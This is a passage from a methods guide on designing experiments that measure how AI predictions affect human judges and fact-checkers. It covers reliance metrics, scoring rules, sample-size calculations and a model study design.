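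Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct barely changed. The judges had learned nothing new about the score's accuracy, so the changes in how much they relied on it had little to do with whether it was right.

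## How to design an experiment on assisted decisions

Researchers who run an experiment can decide who sees a prediction, what else those people know and what they earn for a right answer, though they can't recreate pressures such as a judge's re-election campaign. Most of these choices make one question easier to answer and another harder, so researchers should decide early whether they mainly want to measure accuracy, reliance or how much people check the evidence.

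### Which groups to compare

The simplest experiment measures augmentation by comparing people who see an AI's predictions with people who don't. To test for complementarity, researchers must also score the AI alone on the same cases. This takes almost no extra work, but most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update didn't include it.

To find out whether people's own information matters, researchers have to vary it separately from access to the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they gave or withheld patients' histories. They can then compare the AI's effect on people who have the information with its effect on people who don't. Researchers should also tell participants what information the AI lacks. Otherwise, participants may fail to use their own information only because they think the AI has it too.

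Researchers don't need a separate group to test the ideal combination of human judgments and AI predictions, because they can calculate it afterwards. The rule for combining them works better if people give probabilities, because a yes or no doesn't show how sure they were.

This calculation is worth doing on pilot data, before the main experiment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the best combination of their judgements would barely have improved on the AI alone, so no change to the screen could have produced much complementarity. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, but their results are less informative about workplaces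 where the AI is much more accurate than people.

### Whether to ask for a first answer

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's prediction shows whether the prediction changed their minds, but having to think about the case first may also make them more careful or more attached to their own opinion. It also prevents a proper test of whether predictions stop people from checking the evidence themselves (effort crowd-out), because they have finished most of their searching by the time the prediction appears. A study of effort crowd-out must show the prediction at the start.

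Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in an experiment on predicting rearrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable score differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that people used the AI equally well. It is safest to assign people or cases to each order at random and compare the results.

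### Fresh cases or repeated ones

Another way to get an unaided answer is to show the same person the same case twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The person may remember the case the second time. Using different cases would avoid that problem, but the experiment could then no longer measure how a prediction changes one person's view of a case.

Showing people the same case more than once works only if they have forgotten their earlier answer. Agarwal and colleagues left a gap of at least two weeks, called a washout period, between readings of the same X-ray. They also checked that the gap had worked. Radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

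Agarwal (2022), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan for 30 to 35 radiologists to each read 60 cases in all four conditions, for up to 8,400 readings in total. Because of the washout, the researchers needed a partner that could keep its staff in the study for months, so all of these radiologists came from one hospital group in Vietnam.

Another group of radiologists read each case first without the AI and then with it, so they needed no washout period. This design takes less time, but any improvement could come from the second look instead of the AI. A comparison group that gets a second look without a prediction would separate the two effects.

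Fact-checkers who learn the right answer after judging a statement can't usefully judge it again, however long the gap, so researchers who give feedback need new statements each time.

### How often the AI should be wrong

Good AIs make few mistakes, which makes it hard to study how people respond to those mistakes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used an AI that identified fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. Each participant judged 16 reviews, so a random selection would have included about two that the AI got wrong. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so each would have seen roughly one case where they were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers instead chose eight reviews that the AI had classified correctly and eight that it had misclassified.

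This gave them about four times as many useful cases, but participants worked with an AI that was right only about half the time. Their overall accuracy therefore can't show how people would do with the real AI. Researchers can reweight the results to match the real AI's 86% accuracy, but this is valid only if people treat an AI that is often wrong as they would treat one that is usually right, and they probably won't if they receive feedback.

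Choosing cases by whether the AI was wrong also makes any probability shown to participants an unreliable guide to whether the AI is right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the eight claims covered every combination of true or false claim, right or wrong prediction, and high or low certainty, so the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used its prediction 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low, which is usually sensible but couldn't help them in this experiment.

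A better method is to include extra cases on which the AI is *unsure*. If a calibrated AI gives statements a 55% chance of being true, 55% of them will be true, however many of them the researchers select. The researchers can then weight the results to match the normal mix of cases. Participants will still see more uncertain predictions than they would at work, which may lower their opinion of the AI.

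### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Suppose a participant thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true, and researchers deduct money in proportion to the error, up to $1. Reporting 70% then costs 42 cents on average, while reporting 100% costs only 30 cents, so the participant does better by exaggerating. If researchers deduct money in proportion to the *squared* error instead, reporting 70% costs 21 cents on average and reporting 100% costs 30 cents. Reporting 70% now has the lowest average cost of any possible report, so the squared rule is proper.

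People who dislike risk may still move their answers towards 50% to avoid a large loss. Both experiments by Agarwal and colleagues addressed this with a method from Hossain and Okui, in which accuracy affects the chance of winning a fixed prize. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the number is larger than the squared error. If someone believes the probability is 70%, they can expect to win 79% of the time by reporting 70%, and 70% of the time by reporting 100%. Because there is only one prize, even a cautious person should choose the answer that gives the better chance of winning it.

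Few participants will work this out for themselves. The researchers told them they would earn more for more accurate answers, and participants could click a button to see the formula.

If an experiment asks people for one answer before they see the AI's prediction and another after, both answers should be able to affect their pay. If pay depends only on the final answer, people who know that a prediction is coming may hardly think about the first. Their accuracy would then rise sharply once they saw the prediction, but much of that gain would be due to their low effort on the first answer. Paying for one of the two answers, chosen at random, gives people a reason to take both seriously.

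### Recording searches, time and doubt

It is better to measure participants' effort in several ways than in one. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, participants clicked the search link on 36% of statements but reported using an outside source on 64%. Counting only clicks would have missed much of the checking. Time is also an imperfect measure, because a long pause may mean careful reading or a break. Agarwal and colleagues limited the influence of such pauses by replacing the longest and shortest 5% of times with the values at those cut-offs.

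Warren and colleagues showed the evidence inside the experiment's own window so they could record whether people opened it. This also kept the evidence from changing during the study, as web pages can. But participants received two documents that someone else had found, so the experiment couldn't measure how well people search.

Researchers should also record when people would rather not answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports that people with AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. An experiment that forces everyone to choose can't detect this. But if people can skip cases, those who answer only the easy ones will look more accurate. Jain and colleagues let raters say that they couldn't assess a sentence confidently, but counted this as a wrong answer. Researchers could instead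 ask for a probability on every case and, separately, whether the person would pass the case to a colleague.

### Participants who use their own AI

Online participants assigned to work without AI may still consult a chatbot in another window. Agarwal and colleagues cite surveys from around the time of their 2024 experiment in which most Prolific users said they had never used AI on the platform, and fewer than 10% said they used it often. Their own unassisted participants also gave answers that had little in common with GPT-4o's. This evidence suggests that chatbot use was not a serious problem in 2024, but a new study would have to check again.

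AI's benefit looks smaller if people in the unassisted group secretly use it. If AI raises accuracy by 3 points but a fifth of the unassisted group use an equally helpful AI, the measured gain is only 2.4 points. Detecting that gain takes about 56% more judgements than detecting the full 3 points. Researchers can look for pasted text, visits to other windows and unassisted answers that match a popular model's unusually closely. They can also ask participants at the end whether they used AI, after promising that the answer won't affect payment. Blocking other windows would prevent some of this, but would also block the searching that the experiment is meant to study.

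### Practice and order

A single session may give the wrong idea of how useful an AI will be after a month. In Jain and colleagues' study, assistance that had seemed useful stopped helping once raters had practised. To measure such a change, researchers have to bring back people from both the assisted and the unassisted groups, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of practice. Repeat sessions cost more, and the people who return may be unusually keen.

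Even in one session, people get faster and may get better. Agarwal and colleagues had everyone practise on five statements that didn't count, and then randomized the order of the conditions. They also repeated the analysis using only the first condition each person encountered, which no earlier condition could have influenced. To keep fast raters from supplying more of the data, Jain and colleagues used only the first 28 sentences from each person in their first round.

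### Checking the answer key

Errors in the answer key matter more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues examined 50 random statements from their database, disagreed with the label on three, and found too little evidence for a clear answer on another three. If 6% of labels are wrong, a perfect fact-checker will score 94%, and an AI that is 95% accurate will look only slightly better than one that is 90% accurate.

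An audit has to include cases where the AI and the label agree. If researchers recheck only the disagreements, they will correct labels in the AI's favour but miss cases where both are wrong. The auditors also shouldn't see the AI's answer, since it could influence them as easily as it does participants. Careful audits take hours of skilled work, so most studies can audit only a sample.

### A pilot in which people ignored the AI

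Warren and colleagues piloted their fact-checking task with five people, who thought aloud as they worked. At first, participants had to judge whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, the researchers noticed that participants often read the evidence and skipped the AI's verdict and explanation. Participants didn't need the AI because they had the documents and unlimited time.

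The researchers changed the question so that participants had to imagine they were about to publish an assessment of the claim, and choose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". Participants had five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanations disappeared. The last two people in the pilot paid more attention to the AI.

With the new question, participants judged the prediction itself, which suited a study of how explanations affect reliance. An editor with a deadline faces a similar choice. But participants no longer had to say whether the claim was true, so the experiment couldn't measure their accuracy and therefore couldn't test for augmentation or complementarity.

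The option to ask for more research also made mistakes harder to define. Choosing it when the AI is right isn't clearly an error, because the evidence may be too thin to justify publishing. The researchers asked people why they wanted more research, which revealed what some of them thought of the AI's prediction. Those who replied that the AI was incorrect had in effect given a verdict, but those who said they needed more information had not. Participants received a fixed £4.50, so unlike people in a newsroom, they lost nothing by asking for more research.

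Most importantly, the change meant that researchers could no longer see whether people would ignore the AI. If people with good evidence and enough time don't look at a prediction, that suggests they may not need it. Three people are too few to establish this, but a larger study could hide the prediction until participants click on it, ask them whether the claim is true, and record who looked at the prediction and whether they did so before or after reading the evidence.

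### Three measures of reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, which *Knowing About Knowing* defines as the share of final decisions that match the AI's. Eight of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used it.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
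- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

For the doctors who classified electrocardiograms, RAIR was 41% and RSR was 86%.

Guo and colleagues instead ask how much accuracy people lose, and why. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, which causes what the researchers call reliance loss. They can also follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss.

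The earlier example of a person who knows the subject of half the statements shows how the measures differ. Suppose there are 200 statements and, as before, people alone are right on 90% of the familiar ones and 50% of the unfamiliar ones, while an independent AI is right on 80% of each. People and the AI then give the same answer on 124 statements, and both are right on 112 of these. People never change an answer that the AI shares, so the table shows only the results for the other 76 statements, with each of two screens that display the prediction.

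| Subject, and who is right | Statements | Followed the AI with screen A | Followed the AI with screen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, AI right | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Familiar, person right | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, AI right | 40 | 16 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar, person right | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| All disagreements | 76 | 30 | 50 |

The best policy is to follow the AI in the 50 disagreements on unfamiliar subjects and in none of the others. This would give 170 right answers, or 85%. People with screen A followed the AI only 30 times. If all 30 had been on unfamiliar subjects, they would have been right on about 158 statements, or 79%, so their reliance loss is 6 points. They were actually right on 148, or 74%, so their discrimination loss is 5 points.

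| Measure | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 74% | 79% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77% | 87% |
| RAIR | 19/48 = 40% | 34/48 = 71% |
| RSR | 17/28 = 61% | 12/28 = 43% |
| Reliance loss | 6 points | 0 points |
| Discrimination loss | 5 points | 6 points |

Agreement is hard to interpret because someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it on 62% of statements. Screen B raises RAIR and lowers RSR, which means people follow the AI more both when it is right and when it is wrong. With screen B, they follow it exactly as often as they should, so a researcher who saw RSR fall to 43% would be wrong to conclude that they trust the AI too much and try to make them more sceptical. They lose 6 points because they follow it on 13 familiar statements and overrule it on 13 unfamiliar ones, so they need help telling familiar statements from unfamiliar ones.

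Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Bansal and colleagues' data. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases.

The decision-theoretic measure requires more from the data. If the researchers in the example had not recorded which subjects were familiar, the best policy they could have identified was to always follow the AI. But if they used the exact wording of each statement, a flexible enough rule could match every statement to its right answer, which would make the best possible score look far too high. Guo and colleagues recommend using that score as an upper limit and calculating a lower limit from groups of similar cases. They also divide each loss by the best policy's improvement over the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. That improvement is 5 points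 in the example, and the result becomes unstable when it is close to zero.

RAIR and RSR are easier to calculate and compare across studies, and need no statistical model. A study that records people's first answers can report RAIR and RSR along with the two losses. Agreement alone is of little use unless no other measure is available.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose researchers want to detect an increase in accuracy from 73% to 76%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If every judgement is independent, the number they need in each group is approximately

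2 × 7.85 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.03² ≈ 3,440

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks, and 0.73 × 0.27 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Rounding up gives about 3,500.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better fact-checkers than others. If each person makes *m* judgements with a correlation of *r* between them, the experiment needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. With 30 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45, so each group needs about 8,600 judgements from about 286 people.

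Asking more of each person helps less than one might expect:

| Judgements per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,075 | 508 |
| 30 | 8,575 | 286 |
| 60 | 13,825 | 230 |

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. A study that splits that many people into two groups and has each person make 30 judgements can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, but not 3. Many studies that found no significant effect may therefore have missed a useful one.

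Researchers need fewer judgements if everyone works in every condition, because differences in ability then largely cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues had 16,000 judgements under each of their five policies and calculated that they could detect a difference of 1.4 points. For that difference, the formula gives about 15,800 judgements per policy if they are fully independent. However, what people learn in one condition may affect how they behave in the next.

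To test whether people's own information changes the AI's effect, researchers need four groups instead of two. They also need twice as many judgements in each group, because they are comparing two differences. Detecting a 3-point change in the AI's effect therefore takes four times as many judgements in total as detecting a 3-point effect.

The number of cases matters too. Warren and colleagues' 208 participants all judged the same eight claims, so a few unusual claims could have changed the results however many people took part. Agarwal and colleagues drew from almost 42,000 statements and accounted for the similarity between judgements of the same statement.

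### A model design for fact-checking

The following design tests whether a current AI's predictions make people more accurate, and whether the effect changes when people can look up evidence. Each of 1,200 participants judges eight new statements in each of five conditions, in random order.

| Condition | Can people search? | When do they see the AI's probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | No | Never |
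| Memory with AI | No | From the start |
| Search alone | Yes | Never |
| Search with AI | Yes | From the start |
| Search, then AI | Yes | After a first answer |

The researchers also score the AI alone on every statement. The main comparison, between searching with and without the AI, measures how much the AI improves accuracy and how much it reduces checking. The two memory conditions show whether the AI helps more when people can't look anything up. The last condition provides the first answers needed for RAIR, RSR and the two losses. Comparing it with "search with AI" shows whether asking for a first answer changes the final one.

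**Statements.** The researchers write 2,400 new statements from recent documents, so that the AI can't find the answer key online. Two people label each statement separately without seeing the AI's answer, and a third settles disagreements. At two minutes per label, the first two labels for all the statements take 160 hours in total. The researchers calibrate the AI on other statements beforehand. They choose the 2,400 so that the AI gives a third of them a probability between 30% and 70%, and they weight these back to their normal share in the analysis.

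**Procedure.** Participants read what the AI can and can't look up, answer questions about it and practise on five statements. They give a probability for each statement and say whether they would pass it to a colleague. Before seeing any prediction, they also rate how well they know the subject, so that the experiment can measure discrimination loss. They aren't told the right answers, because professional fact-checkers often don't learn them either. This prevents participants from learning when the AI is reliable.

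A search tool inside the experiment records every query and page. The memory conditions allow 20 seconds per statement, which leaves little time to look anything up elsewhere but also limits how long people can think. The search conditions have no time limit. Everyone receives a fixed fee and a chance of a prize under the squared-error rule. Because the fee is fixed, time spent checking lowers people's hourly pay. When people give two answers, the computer picks one at random to count.

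**Precision.** The design produces 9,600 judgements per condition. If the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.05 and the AI's predictions are normally uncertain for 15% of statements, the experiment could detect a difference of about 2.2 points between two conditions. It could also detect a change of about 3.2 points in the AI's effect when people can search. These figures don't include any precision gained by comparing people with themselves.

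**Practice.** Three hundred participants, chosen at random, return for three more sessions of 40 statements with searching allowed. Half always see the predictions and half never do. A group this size can reveal only differences of about 4 points or more in any one session, and if many people drop out, the difference must be larger to be detected.

**Analysis.** The researchers register the comparisons, weights and rules for excluding participants before collecting data. They fit the ideal combination of the "search alone" answers and the AI's probabilities on half of the statements and test it on the other half.

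A team with less money should drop the two memory conditions first. With about 680 people judging 24 statements each, it could still detect a 3-point gain from the AI among people who can search. But it couldn't tell whether being able to search had made the AI more useful or less.
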